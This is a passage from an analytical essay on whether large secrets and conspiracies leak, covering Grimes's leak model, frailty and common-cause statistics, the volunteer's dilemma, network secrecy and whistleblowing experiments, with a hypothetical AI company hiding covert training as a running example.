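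Bauch, the paper's editor, suggested in a reply to nmrqip that future work could supply more values of p. Ross argues that more exposed cases would not help, since the people behind secrets that stay hidden may punish disclosure more harshly or choose their confidants more carefully. More cases would then make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong for those secrets. Ross adds that Grimes's lower bound works only if PRISM was "the pinnacle of discretion", meaning that no other large group could have kept a secret better, an assumption that nothing in the paper supports.

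Grimes admits that using exposed conspiracies might have made his estimate of p too high. But he argues that his other choices were so cautious that the true p for most conspiracies is probably much higher than he estimated, and he points out that even relatively small conspiracies, such as Watergate, came out quickly. He thinks that when a conspiracy stays secret, it is most likely because few people were involved.

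Part of this reply is good. If 300 people knew about PRISM instead of 30,000, the inflated headcount made p a hundred times too low, which could easily outweigh the effect of selection. But Watergate doesn't support his argument, because it is another exposed conspiracy and has the same selection bias. He also never estimates the size of either effect. Because the two biases push p in opposite directions by unknown amounts, 4.09 in a million can't be treated as a lower bound, an upper bound or a best guess.

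The caution also disappears when Grimes turns to the moon landings, because he counts everyone at NASA just as he counted everyone at the NSA. Suppose that 1% of the staff would be in on the secret in each case. His p is then a hundred times too low for a real insider and his N is a hundred times too high, so the errors cancel in the product pN. The selection bias remains, and it makes the hoax seem likely to fail sooner than it would.

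Economists who study cartels and corporate fraud have methods for estimating how many cases go undetected, but Grimes made no such adjustment. Ross thinks it would be infeasible for social scientists to measure p directly instead. The subjects would have to resemble real conspirators, with a talent for dishonesty and little sense of guilt, and face life-changing penalties for talking. Ethics boards would be unlikely to approve such a study.

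### Must a large secret leak, and would anyone believe it?

Long before Grimes estimated leak rates, philosophers were arguing about whether conspiracies can last. Karl Popper thought that few conspiracies succeed because few things turn out as intended, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*. The more recent debate owes much to Keeley (1999), whose *Of Conspiracy Theories* considered the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. Some people believed that agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms knew about the attack in advance and covered up their failure to stop it.

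Keeley finds it implausible that none of the bureau's local staff would have told anyone, even a lover or a relative, out of guilt or self-interest. He says modern bureaucracies contain too many people with too many different aims for anyone to control them, and that even intelligence agencies have frequent leaks and rumours.

Hagen replies that we have no idea how many secrets people tell their lovers. The lover may tell nobody, or the story may become one more rumour that outsiders ignore. He also doubts that leaks are as common as Keeley suggests, since intelligence agencies presumably run covert operations constantly and we rarely hear about them. He cites Fletcher Prouty, who was the link between the American military and the CIA in the early 1960s and described how officials divided plans into compartments so that no single leak could reveal much. This is a fair answer to Keeley, but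 it has the same gap that Hagen criticises in Grimes. Nobody in this debate has a count of the secrets, and without one a steady stream of leaks proves little.

Keeley has a better argument, which is that a conspiracy theory becomes less believable as it has to implicate more people. This argument doesn't depend on anyone wanting to confess. When the FBI investigated the bombing and reported no such plot, believers had to add the FBI to the conspiracy, and they had to add the press when reporters found nothing either. A theory about a few agents became one about several institutions. Keeley accepts that conspirators plant false evidence, so he doesn't fault believers for doubting the official story at first, but he objects to how much they must doubt as the years go by.

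Ross gives the best reply to this, pointing out that conspirators can fool investigators instead of recruiting them. A small team of agents could have hidden its part in the bombing so well that honest investigations by the FBI and the press found nothing. The conspiracy would then stay small no matter how many people looked into it. Ross concedes that this argument doesn't work for alleged hoaxes about climate change or the shape of the Earth, which would have to involve many scientists.

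The philosopher Lee Basham thinks that journalists and officials might discover a conspiracy and keep quiet about it without joining it. Buzaglo (2025), in *Toxic Conspiracy Theories as Epistemically Illuminating Falsehoods*, explains Basham's idea of a "toxic truth", one that would destroy so much public trust that powerful institutions, and even ordinary citizens, would rather not see it published. Hagen adds that a reporter who pursued such a story against her editors' wishes might wreck her career. Keeley, by contrast, describes a free press whose reporters and owners compete for scoops. Even Hagen calls Basham's considerations "far from decisive", and they seem to fit some secrets much better than others. A newspaper might hesitate to reveal a secret government programme, but it would have little reason to suppress news that an AI company had broken its promise to stop training.

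The public may not believe a leak that reaches it. Hagen mentions E. Howard Hunt, a CIA operative who confessed on his deathbed to a marginal role in Kennedy's assassination, and Lloyd Jowers, who said he had played a small part in the murder of Martin Luther King. A jury in a civil case accepted Jowers's account, but the government dismissed it and the press paid little attention. Hagen argues that a confession alone rarely changes the accepted story, without claiming that either man was telling the truth. In his view, even Deep Throat, the secret source in the Watergate scandal, might not have brought down President Nixon without the White House tapes.

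People who think large secrets come out can reply that this scepticism is healthy. Famous crimes attract false confessions, as Hagen acknowledges, and outsiders who believed all of them would usually be wrong. Snowden differed from the NSA's earlier critics by taking documents with him. If that is typical, the number of insiders who could prove the secret matters more than the number who know it.

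Ross also argues that even if large conspiracies always come out eventually, this cannot show that one only weeks or months old would have come out by now. Showing that requires a leak rate, however poor the estimate. Hagen credits the philosopher David Coady with observing that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy, because they have already achieved their aim by the time anybody exposes them.

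## Why insiders do not leak independently

Insiders' decisions to leak are linked because insiders work side by side, notice what happens to colleagues who complain, and lose their jobs in the same layoffs. These links can greatly change the chance of exposure even if the average leak rate stays the same. Grimes justifies using his Poisson formula for leaks by noting that it works for cars arriving at a traffic light and for radiation damage to DNA, but a driver's arrival at a light doesn't depend on who got there before her.

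### Tight secrets and leaky ones

Suppose that half of all secrets have a hazard of 0.5 a year and the other half 0.1, and that outsiders can't tell which is which. (The medical article *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* uses the same figures for patients with and without an undiscovered genetic risk.) The average hazard starts at 0.3. After five years, 61% of the low-hazard secrets are still safe but only 8% of the high-hazard ones, so the average hazard among the survivors has halved to 0.15, even though the hazard of each individual secret hasn't changed.

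Statisticians call such hidden differences frailty. The usual model gives each secret a multiplier z, so that its leak rate is z times the average rate p and its chance of lasting t years is exp(−zpNt). Suppose z has an average of 1 and follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for quantities that can't be negative. Averaging over all values of z then gives

S(t) = (1 + pNt/k)^(−k)

as Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, show for human mortality. The number k is the shape of the distribution. Secrets differ more when k is small, and when k is very large the formula turns back into exp(−pNt).

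At k = 0.5, the leakiest tenth of secrets leak at more than 2.7 times the average rate, and the tightest tenth at less than a sixtieth of it. If pNt is 3, the chance of survival is 38%, compared with 5% under the simple model. The difference is even larger in the tail, where few secrets survive. At Grimes's leak rate, the moon hoax would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 1.8 years under the simple model, but in 119 years with k = 0.5, because the hoax might have been very well kept.

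The hazard is now pN/(1 + pNt/k), which falls with time. In the example with pNt = 3, it is a seventh of its starting value. An observer who hears nothing for years should therefore conclude that there may be no secret, and that if there is one, it is probably well kept, so further silence will be weak evidence. For the imaginary AI developer with 300 insiders and an average leak rate of 1%, six months of silence lowers a 20% probability that a secret exists to 11%, compared with 5% in the simple model. After two years, the probability is still 6.5%, compared with 0.06% in the simple model.

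The frailty model also quantifies the bias in learning from exposed secrets. By one of Vaupel and Missov's formulas, secrets that come out at a given age have on average 1 + 1/k times the leak rate of those still safe at that age, which is three times the rate when k = 0.5.

Differences between people matter much less than differences between secrets. If each of the developer's 300 insiders has a separate multiplier, drawn from the same distribution, talkative and discreet people nearly balance out, and the chance of six months' silence rises only from 22.3% to 22.5%. They don't balance out if everyone shares one multiplier, for instance because they all signed the same harsh contract. *A tutorial on frailty models* calls this common multiplier a shared frailty.

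Nobody knows the right k for secrets. A secret comes out only once, and frailty cannot be estimated from one event per subject without assuming how each subject's own hazard changes with age (Lindqvist 2021, *Slides 15*). If old secrets leak less often than new ones, that could be because the leakier ones have already come out, or because insiders grow used to keeping quiet.

Some projects may contain nobody who would ever talk. Caroni, Crowder and Kimber, in *Proportional Hazards Models With Discrete Frailty*, study a similar problem in manufacturing, where a product fails only if it has a flaw and the number of flaws varies. They mention a test of 4,156 integrated circuits in which 28 failed within 593 hours and none of the others failed in the next 777. If the number of willing leakers on a project follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, and each exposes the secret at rate r, then

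S(t) = exp(−m(1 − exp(−rt)))

If projects have an average of one willing leaker each, and each willing leaker takes an average of one year to act, the chance that the secret is still safe is 67% after six months and 42% after two years. It never falls below 37%, the share of projects that start with no willing leaker. The model is fair for a few years, but over longer periods people may change their minds.

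### Events that affect everyone at once

A layoff, a scandal or a new whistleblower law can prompt many insiders to talk in the same week. Engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s, because backup pumps in a nuclear plant are of little use if one flood disables them all. *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, by Stott, Britton and colleagues, reviews methods for modeling such failures for NASA.

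The beta-factor model is the simplest model of failures that share a cause. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every component together, and that the rest are independent. For N insiders who each leak at rate p, the hazard is (1 − β)pN + βp. If β is 1, either all of them talk or none do, so 300 people are no more likely to expose a secret than one.

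A more realistic version has shocks that affect some people and not others. Let each insider leak spontaneously at rate r, let shocks arrive u times a year, and let each insider have a chance v of talking in response to any one shock. Then

S(t) = exp(−[rN + u(1 − (1 − v)^N)]t)

Suppose the developer's 1% leak rate is made up of 0.1% from spontaneous leaks and 0.9% from shocks. Shocks come every two years on average, and each one gives every insider a 1.8% chance of talking. The secret then has a 67% chance of surviving six months, compared with 22% if all leaks were independent. The average number of leaks is the same in both cases, but a shock typically produces five or six at once, when one is enough to expose the secret.

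Engineers also record how many components fail together in each event. If m is the average number of insiders who speak at a time, the number of separate events per year is pN/m, and

S(t) = exp(−pNt/m)

If insiders always speak or stay silent as teams of ten, for instance, the calculation uses the developer's 30 teams instead of its 300 people, and the chance that nobody leaks for six months is 86%.

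These calculations divide a fixed number of leaks among fewer occasions. A shock that adds to the usual leak rate has the opposite effect. Suppose each of the developer's insiders normally has only a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, so that the secret has an 86% chance of lasting six months. Then the company sacks a popular executive, which gives each insider a 1% chance of talking. The chance that at least one does so is 95%. Silence in such a week is therefore much stronger evidence against a secret than silence in a quiet year. An observer who had thought a secret 20% likely would lower that estimate to about 1%.

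As with frailty, the numbers are hard to find. Stott and colleagues point out that you can't get the rate of shocks directly from failure records, since a shock that breaks nothing doesn't appear in them. They also warn against applying factors from nuclear plants to spacecraft, because the nuclear figures depend on how the plants test their equipment.

### Waiting for somebody else to speak

An insider who wants the secret out may still hope that a colleague will take the risk. Diekmann (1985) analysed this kind of situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Archetti (2009) retells his example in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*. A group of prisoners will each serve ten years unless at least one confesses, in which case anyone who confesses serves one year and the rest go free.

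Suppose each of N insiders gains b if anyone reveals the secret, and an insider who reveals it loses c, which is less than b. Each decides separately and stays silent with probability q.

An insider who speaks gets b − c for certain. One who stays silent gets b unless the other N − 1 are silent too, which is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. If speaking paid better, everyone would speak, and then each would prefer to leave it to the others. If silence paid better, everyone would be silent, and then each would prefer to speak. So in equilibrium the two must be equal:

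b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1))

This gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that nobody speaks is q multiplied by itself N times:

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

With a cost of half the benefit, the results are as follows.

| Insiders | Chance that a given insider speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 46% |
| 300 | 0.23% | 49.9% |

Each extra insider is one more person who might speak, but also makes the others less willing to speak, and the second effect is slightly larger. As the group grows, the chance that nobody speaks approaches c/b, and the expected number of speakers levels off at about 0.7, whether there are 300 insiders or 30,000.

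Strategic waiting protects secrets shared by very many people, but it also means that a per-person leak rate taken from a large organisation can make secrets shared by fewer people look much too safe. Grimes divided the risk to PRISM among 30,000 people. At his rate, a secret with 300 insiders has a 0.06% chance of exposure in six months. If the total hazard is instead the same for any large group, the 300 insiders have PRISM's whole hazard of about 0.12 a year, and the chance of exposure in six months is 5.6%.

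*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments typically fail to confirm the theory's prediction that larger groups are more often silent. One possible reason is that some people don't wait for others to act. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) distinguishes "let-me-do-it" types, who would rather do a good deed themselves, from "last-resort" types, who act only if nobody else will.

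Let-me-do-it types, who would speak whatever the others do, change the outcome only if they are common enough. If each of the 300 insiders has a 0.1% chance of being one, the others speak slightly less often, and the chance that nobody speaks stays at 50%. If each has a 1% chance, the others all stay silent, and the chance that nobody speaks falls to 5%. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, gets a similar result by assuming that people dislike unknown odds. In her model, large groups contain some people who always volunteer and others who never do, so somebody is certain to act.

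Diekmann's game also assumes that every insider wants the secret to come out. Many people on a covert project presumably don't, and N should count only those who do. Diekmann notes that a rational player has a definite best choice only if the players can talk freely and so agree on who speaks. Archetti suggests that without such an agreement, the person with the least to lose by speaking will act first. In a company, that might be someone who already has another job. But insiders kept apart from each other may not know who that is, or whether a colleague has already gone to a regulator.

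### Trust, shared guilt and punishment

Organisers choose whom to tell, and they will probably start with the people they trust most. As the project grows, they have to include others. Suppose the second recruit is twice as likely to talk as the first, the third is three times as likely, and so on. If the first has a leak rate of r, the hazard with N insiders is

rN(N + 1)/2

The leak hazard grows roughly as the square of the number of insiders, as in one of Steele's models. The first 30 recruits on a project of 300 are a tenth of the people but account for only 1% of the hazard. A small, hand-picked group may therefore be far less likely to leak than you would expect from scaling down a large organisation's leak rate by headcount.

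Once people have taken part, their own guilt gives them a reason to keep quiet. Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, models this for British hospitals. A whistleblower reports a problem, and colleagues who privately believe the report must decide whether to support it. Anyone who gives evidence invites questions about their own conduct, and if the report fails, they have made enemies for nothing. In the model, colleagues support a report only if the wrongdoing is more serious than

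θ* = [k + h + (s/(1 − s))·D]/B

Here k is the trouble of giving evidence (not the shape of a gamma distribution), h is the expected harm from having one's own conduct examined, and D is what a colleague gains by staying silent when a report fails. B is the benefit, per unit of seriousness, of having backed a successful report, and s is the share of colleagues who must back a report before management acts.

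With k = 1, D = 2, B = 1 and s = 0.5, colleagues who have nothing to hide support a report if the seriousness of the wrongdoing exceeds 3. If testifying would also incriminate them, adding a loss of 3, the threshold doubles to 6. If they have nothing to hide but management wants to hear from 80% of them, the threshold is 9.

Ercole concludes that protecting whistleblowers' jobs can produce more reports without making management accept more of them. In a leak model, this would mean more leaks but no more exposures. He proposes an amnesty for colleagues who give evidence, modelled on the leniency competition authorities offer cartel members. His argument applies best where outsiders depend on testimony rather than documents.

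Punishing one insider can silence many. Ercole recounts that when consultants at the Countess of Chester Hospital raised the alarm about deaths of newborn babies, executives sent them into mediation with the nurse they had reported and made them apologise to her in writing. If insiders leak independently, as exp(−pNt) assumes, sacking one of 300 lowers the hazard by a third of 1%. In the volunteer's dilemma, the sacking also raises everyone's estimate of c, what a person loses by speaking. If c rises from half to four-fifths of b, what each person gains if someone speaks, the chance that nobody in a large group speaks rises from 50% to 80%. If c exceeds b, nobody speaks.

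Grimes assumed the reverse, that getting rid of insiders would make the survivors panic and talk. Both assumptions can hold, because silence doesn't protect anyone in his scenario, whereas an employer who punishes only those who talk gives the rest a good reason to stay silent.

### When one leak leads to another

An insider may tell a friend at the company who tells nobody outside it. That isn't a leak, but it creates another insider. If each person who learns the secret passes it on to an average of R others, where R is less than 1, then N original insiders eventually become

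N/(1 − R)

At R = 0.8, the developer's 300 insiders become 1,500. With a leak rate of 0.1% and gossip that spreads quickly, the chance that the secret survives six months falls from 86% to 47%. If R is 1 or more, the secret keeps spreading until everyone within reach knows it. This calculation may overstate the danger, because people who know only by hearsay can't prove it. A partial leak to outsiders has the same effect if it lets other employees figure out what their own project is for.

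Speaking can also become safer as more people do it. Cashman (2026), in *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, assumes that retaliation against each person weakens as the group of named critics grows. This reverses the incentive in Diekmann's game, where every additional speaker makes the next one less necessary. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on the evidence, since one person with a convincing document may be enough, while people who can offer only their word need others to speak too.

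Cashman proposes a contract under which insiders privately sign a statement and an administrator publishes the names only if enough people sign. It works only if a few people are already committed to speaking and the required number is low enough to reach. The gain is modest in his numerical example, where people join when an index of how favourable conditions are reaches 0.618, compared with 0.643 if they had to speak openly. An employer could also set up a fake contract to collect the names of potential critics.

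*The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a game between these two, in which the cost of volunteering falls as more people volunteer. If the cost is low enough, a larger group can be more likely to produce a volunteer.

Clustered leaks are much more dangerous to a secret if outsiders won't believe a single witness, and in all three of Grimes's cases, earlier warnings had failed. The table shows the chance of exposure within six months for the developer with 300 insiders and a leak rate of 1%. A leak now means any attempt to speak, including one that a sceptical reporter would ignore.

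| Witnesses needed | Insiders speak independently | Insiders speak in groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 26% |
| 3 | 19% | 26% |
| 5 | 2% | 26% |

If one witness is enough to expose a secret, it is more likely to come out when witnesses act independently. If exposure takes five witnesses, the secret is thirteen or fourteen times as likely to come out when they speak together as when they act independently.

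### Networks of people who share a secret

Grimes suggested agent-based models as future work. Each simulated insider would have rules for dealing with the others and a personality based on psychological data. The simulation would show how often secrets came out. Researchers who study terrorist and criminal groups have developed a related approach, in which they model the group as a network and examine how its connections affect its safety.

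*A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes one such measure. The secrecy of a network is

S = Σ αᵢuᵢ

where αᵢ is the chance that the authorities identify member i first, and uᵢ is the share of the network that stays hidden afterwards. A second measure, information, is higher when members are fewer steps apart, and the best network has the highest product of the two.

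Suppose a group has ten members who are equally likely to be captured, and a captured member always gives away their contacts. A star network, in which nine people each know only the leader, scores 0.40. A fully connected network, in which everybody knows everybody, scores zero because one arrest exposes the whole group. If each contact has only a 10% chance of being given away, the ranking reverses, and the star scores 0.49 while the fully connected network scores 0.81. Compartments are therefore worth the lost efficiency only if members are likely to betray each other.

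*A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) finds a similar trade-off. In the safest design that still connects everyone, half of the members form a core and each of the others is linked to a single core member, which concentrates the danger in the core. *Complex Systems of Secrecy* (2023) finds that the offshore networks of oligarchs depend on a few highly connected wealth managers, whose removal would do the most damage. A leak model that gives a wealth manager and a minor client the same p leaves out this difference between them.

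The same pattern appears among AI agents that pass messages to each other. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), the share of secrets that reached an unauthorised agent depended on how the agents were connected. In one comparison, a group of four agents leaked more than a group of seven.

None of these models can supply a leak rate. Those for terrorist groups mostly calculate the damage after someone is caught, and do little to predict how soon an insider will decide to talk. The models are also hard to test. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025) points out that researchers can rarely survey covert networks, so they reconstruct them from public records, wiretaps and informants. These sources presumably contain the least data on the groups that kept their secrets best.

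### What lengthens a secret's life and what shortens it

Frailty (unmeasured differences in leak risk), team loyalty, waiting for others to speak first, shared guilt and fear of punishment all tend to make a secret last longer. Gossip, safety in numbers and events that add to the usual leak risk shorten its life. Careful selection helps keep a small group quiet, but a large group may need more people than there are trustworthy candidates. When leaks cluster, a secret lasts longer if one witness is enough to expose it, but clustering can shorten its life if outsiders want several witnesses.

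The sizes of these effects can be compared for 300 insiders with an average leak rate of 0.1% a year.

| Assumption | Chance that the secret lasts two years |
|---|---|
| Independent insiders | 55% |
| Leak rates vary between secrets (k = 0.5) | 67% |
| A punishment at the start halves everyone's leak rate | 74% |
| Insiders speak only in teams of ten | 94% |
| Gossip quickly turns 300 insiders into 1,500 | 5% |
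| One extra shock gives each insider a 1% chance of talking | 3% |

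## Experiments and surveys on who reveals a secret

In Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma, a secret gets slightly safer as more people want it out, because each of them is more likely to leave the leak to somebody else. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) reports an experiment in which groups of two to twelve people played the game twenty times for money. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but contrary to the theory, it became rarer for nobody in the group to volunteer.

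They explain the difference by adding noise to the theory, which otherwise assumes that everyone always picks the better option. Players sometimes volunteer on a whim or by mistake, and a larger group has more people who might do so. Some players also volunteered much more readily than others.

### Groups of three to three hundred

*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested larger groups by linking laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia. Each of the 648 participants made a single decision. If anyone in a group volunteered, every member received €10, but each volunteer paid €5 in one version of the game and €8 in the other. If nobody volunteered, nobody received anything. The table compares the share who volunteered with the share that Diekmann's formula predicts.

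| People in the group | Volunteered at €5 | Predicted | Volunteered at €8 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
| 15 | 20% | 5% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 39 | 23% | 1.8% | 23% | 0.6% |
| About 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 18% | 0.2% |

At least one person volunteered in 67% of the groups of three when volunteering cost €5, and in 41% when it cost €8. All sixteen larger groups had a volunteer. Only four of the sixteen had more than 15 members, but this small number hardly matters, because a group of 100 is practically certain to include a volunteer when a fifth of people volunteer. In the largest group, which had 103 members, about 22 people paid €5 each, although one payment would have been enough for everybody.

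Team size made no difference to whether people volunteered in a real job. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people through a German online labour market to look for hate speech in forum comments. Each worker rated 30 comments for €0.90 and then learned that the team needed one volunteer to rate 30 more. If anyone agreed, the whole team would get another €0.90. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. About 93% of workers could recall their team's size afterwards.

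In a follow-up experiment, Hillenbrand and colleagues told workers that the extra ratings would serve no purpose beyond the payment. This time, team size affected how many volunteered. People seem to calculate whether somebody else will do a job mainly when they don't care about the job itself. An engineer who thinks covert training is dangerous presumably cares, so she may be less inclined to wait for someone else to act than Diekmann's formula suggests.

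Even people who are willing to act may delay. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by other researchers in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit all of them. In about 84% of the groups someone invested, but in two-thirds of those it happened only in the last moments. Insiders with a secret usually have no deadline, and they may each wait much longer for a colleague to go first.

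### When a second person knows

Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, studied disclosure with a game in which one player offers to share a pot of money with several others. Only some of them, the insiders, know how much it holds. The outsiders can reject an offer that looks unfair. If the pot is small, a fair offer looks unfair to the outsiders, so an insider gains by telling them the truth. If the pot is large, an insider gains nothing by telling them and would do it only for their sake.

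When only one insider could speak, close to 60% of insiders did, whatever the size of the pot. When a second insider could also speak, the share fell to 20% if speaking brought no personal gain, but didn't fall if speaking paid.

If two insiders decide separately and each has a 20% chance of speaking, the chance that at least one does is 36%. The outsiders were therefore less likely to learn the truth from two unselfish insiders than from one. Other experiments found that larger groups produce volunteers more reliably, but they began with groups of two or three, so they did not compare one person with two. In Diekmann's game, when the cost of volunteering is half the benefit, adding a second insider lowers the chance of disclosure as much as adding all later insiders combined. Hillenbrand and colleagues likewise found that workers volunteered more often when their bonus depended only on themselves.

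People seem much less willing to reveal a secret when they know somebody else could, but the number of other people seems to matter little. If each insider's rate of revealing the secret in Choo and colleagues' experiment stayed at 20% as the group grew, a secret would be more likely to come out with five insiders than with one, and with twenty the chance would be about 99%. They didn't test groups that large. Still, for a secret shared by hundreds of people, the experiments fit Diekmann's prediction less well than they fit the simple model's assumption that each extra insider makes a leak more likely.

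They also contradict his account of what insiders do when they expect others to act. Hillenbrand and colleagues found that workers who thought a teammate would volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, even though the teammate's effort would make their own less necessary. If insiders respond to each other in this way, both silence and disclosure will spread, and leaks will come in clusters. Alternatively, generous people may simply assume that others are generous.

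### Rewards, fines and orders

Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, tested whether more people would report wrongdoing if it paid. They put 505 people in groups of five, and everyone began with 100 points, each worth five cents. One player could raise his own total and a second player's to 120 by cutting a third player's to 60. The fourth player's total stayed the same. The fifth learned of this only if one of the other three reported it, and could then deduct points from the wrongdoer. Reporting cost 30 cents. To stop the three insiders from leaving it to each other, the experimenters randomly picked one of them and counted only that person's decision.

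The table shows how many insiders were willing to report under different rules.

| Rule | Gained from the misconduct | Unaffected | Lost by it | All insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 12% | 18% | 71% | 33% |
| Instruction to report | 47% | 41% | 76% | 55% |
| Reward of €0.50 | 44% | 88% | 100% | 77% |
| Reward of €2.50 | 78% | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| Fine of €0.50 for silence | 87% | 93% | 93% | 91% |
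| Fine of €2.50 for silence | 94% | 89% | 100% | 94% |

Each percentage for a single type of insider comes from only 15 to 18 people, so small differences mean little. But the gap between winners (12%) and losers (71%) when there was no incentive is large. Employees who own shares in an AI company would probably gain from a successful covert training run, so they resemble the winners more than the losers.

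The larger reward closed most of that gap, but the smaller one hardly narrowed it. Even the larger reward had less to make up for than it would in a company, because an insider who had gained a euro from the misconduct kept it after reporting. An employee who exposed her company might see her shares collapse, and a reward would have to cover that loss as well as the risk to her career.

Fines for keeping quiet worked best in the experiment, but Schmolke and Utikal point out that an authority that doesn't know about the misconduct is unlikely to know who kept quiet. They see more promise in telling people to report, which costs almost nothing. That is encouraging for proposals to make AI staff sign regular statements about secret work, although the instruction had a clear effect only on insiders who had gained from the misconduct.

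Whether insiders report also depends on who receives the report. In a second experiment with 364 people, insiders who had lost money reported the wrongdoer 76% of the time if the recipient had also lost money, but only 41% of the time if the recipient had gained. Their reluctance was justified, because recipients who had lost money deducted an average of 73 points from the wrongdoer, while those who had gained deducted only 8. A manager whose bonus depends on a covert project is in much the same position as the recipients who had gained.

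Rewards for reporting can backfire when a real colleague could get into trouble. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of Afghanistan's education ministry to report confidentially on whether their colleagues turned up for work. Among employees who heard examples of the penalties absentees might face, 15% reported a colleague without a reward, but only 10% did so with one. Among those guaranteed that the government would never see their reports, 6% reported a colleague without a reward and 12% with one.

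Fiorin's explanation is that people dislike being paid to harm others. That dislike may matter less when the target is a company, though if covert training were a crime, a report could also send colleagues to prison. Beri and Baker still recommend rewards for AI whistleblowers, citing a review of experiments that found rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. They acknowledge that the evidence conflicts on whether money drives out moral motives.

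Schmolke and Utikal summarise a survey in which Feldman and Lobel asked people to imagine discovering a fraud by their employer, and varied the legal incentives to report it. People with a strong inner motive to report said they would do so under almost any law, while those with a weak one were most willing when the rewards or fines were high. Respondents also thought they were more likely to report than other people were, which is a reason to distrust their answers.

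### Conspirators who could save themselves

The insiders in these experiments were mostly bystanders, but economists have also studied conspirators who can escape punishment by confessing. Competition authorities offer this deal, called leniency, to members of price-fixing cartels.

In Hinloopen and Soetevent (2008), *Laboratory evidence on the effectiveness of corporate leniency programs*, groups of three players acted as competing firms. They could form a cartel by exchanging signals about what price they would accept. Fewer cartels formed when leniency was available. According to a later paper, none of those cartels lasted more than one round, and players reported 97% of them.

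In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) had players compete in pairs. Leniency again reduced the number of cartels, but those that still formed were more stable than cartels in a market with no antitrust law. When the player who confessed also received a reward, paid from the other's fine, players formed most of the remaining cartels in order to report their partners and collect the money.

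The conspirators described above could hardly talk to each other, but Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek (2021), in *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust*, let pairs of students discuss anything they liked in a computer chat, which lasted at most 90 seconds when a cartel first formed. A player who confessed alone paid little or no fine, while the partner paid €0.90. Few players did so. The pairs built up trust and settled their disputes, and this leniency delayed cartels but did not prevent them.

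Free conversation may not explain the whole difference. Hinloopen and Soetevent used groups of three, and another experiment that Dijkstra and colleagues cite found that larger cartels break down sooner. Players in the chat experiment could also agree on a plan in advance and wait for an investigation to begin before confessing. But people on a real covert project talk to each other every day, often for years. If a minute and a half of typing can make strangers loyal, an amnesty will probably persuade fewer insiders than the experiments with restricted communication suggest.

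### From thirty cents to a career

The percentages from these games cannot serve as leak rates. If 20% of insiders revealed a secret each year, one shared by 300 insiders would have a half-life of about four days. Grimes's estimate of the yearly leak rate per insider for PRISM is nearly 50,000 times lower than 20%. His figure may be far too low, but large organisations could keep almost nothing secret if their employees talked as readily as players in a laboratory.

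One obvious reason is that the stakes were low in Schmolke and Utikal's game, where a report cost 30 cents and had no consequences once the session ended. An employee who reports may lose her job and friends, or face prosecution if the project is classified. She must also be sure enough of what she has seen to act on it, find someone to tell, and hope that they believe her. The experimenters instead told the players exactly what had happened, asked each of them whether to report it, and delivered every report to somebody with the power to punish.

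Other features of the games could instead make them understate how often people reveal real secrets. The wrongdoing was trivial, and people may risk more to stop something they consider dangerous. A player also decides only once, while an employee who has stayed silent can change her mind at any time.

The comparisons within an experiment are more useful than the percentages, because the low stakes apply to both groups being compared. Insiders who profit from a secret are probably less willing to reveal it in companies as well as in laboratories, and people probably speak up less readily when somebody else could do it. But comparisons can also change direction outside the laboratory, as the effect of rewards did in Afghanistan.

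Asking employees whether they would blow the whistle is not a reliable way to predict whether they will. Schmolke and Utikal note that previous research found only a weak correlation between intending to blow the whistle and doing it.

### Thirty people who spoke

Beri and Baker examined 30 real whistleblowers, who had careers to lose. They picked the cases at random from two public lists of notable cases, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Nearly three-quarters took place in the United States, and three involved the NSA.

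At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87%) seemed to have a moral motive. Beri and Baker knew that whistleblowers like to present themselves as principled, so they compared several accounts of each case and left the motive blank when they weren't sure. Moral motives were rarely the only ones. At least ten people also had a grudge, and eight hoped for some financial benefit.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers faced retaliation, at least 20% lost their jobs unfairly, and four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half, although it helped at least five, including Erin Brockovich, who became famous for exposing Pacific Gas and Electric.

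Despite these risks, only four of the 30 (13%) are known to have sought anonymity, and two of those were later identified. The share among all whistleblowers is probably much higher because, as Beri and Baker point out, a list of notable whistleblowers overrepresents people whose names and stories are public. Someone who quietly tips off a regulator is unlikely to have a Wikipedia page.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported to somebody inside the organisation. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. Whitehurst also reported inside the FBI before going outside. Another study, which did not concentrate on famous cases, found a similar shift. In a leak model, the first leak can therefore come long after an insider decides to object. In between, the employer knows that it has a problem and can stop the misconduct, win the employee over, or get rid of her.

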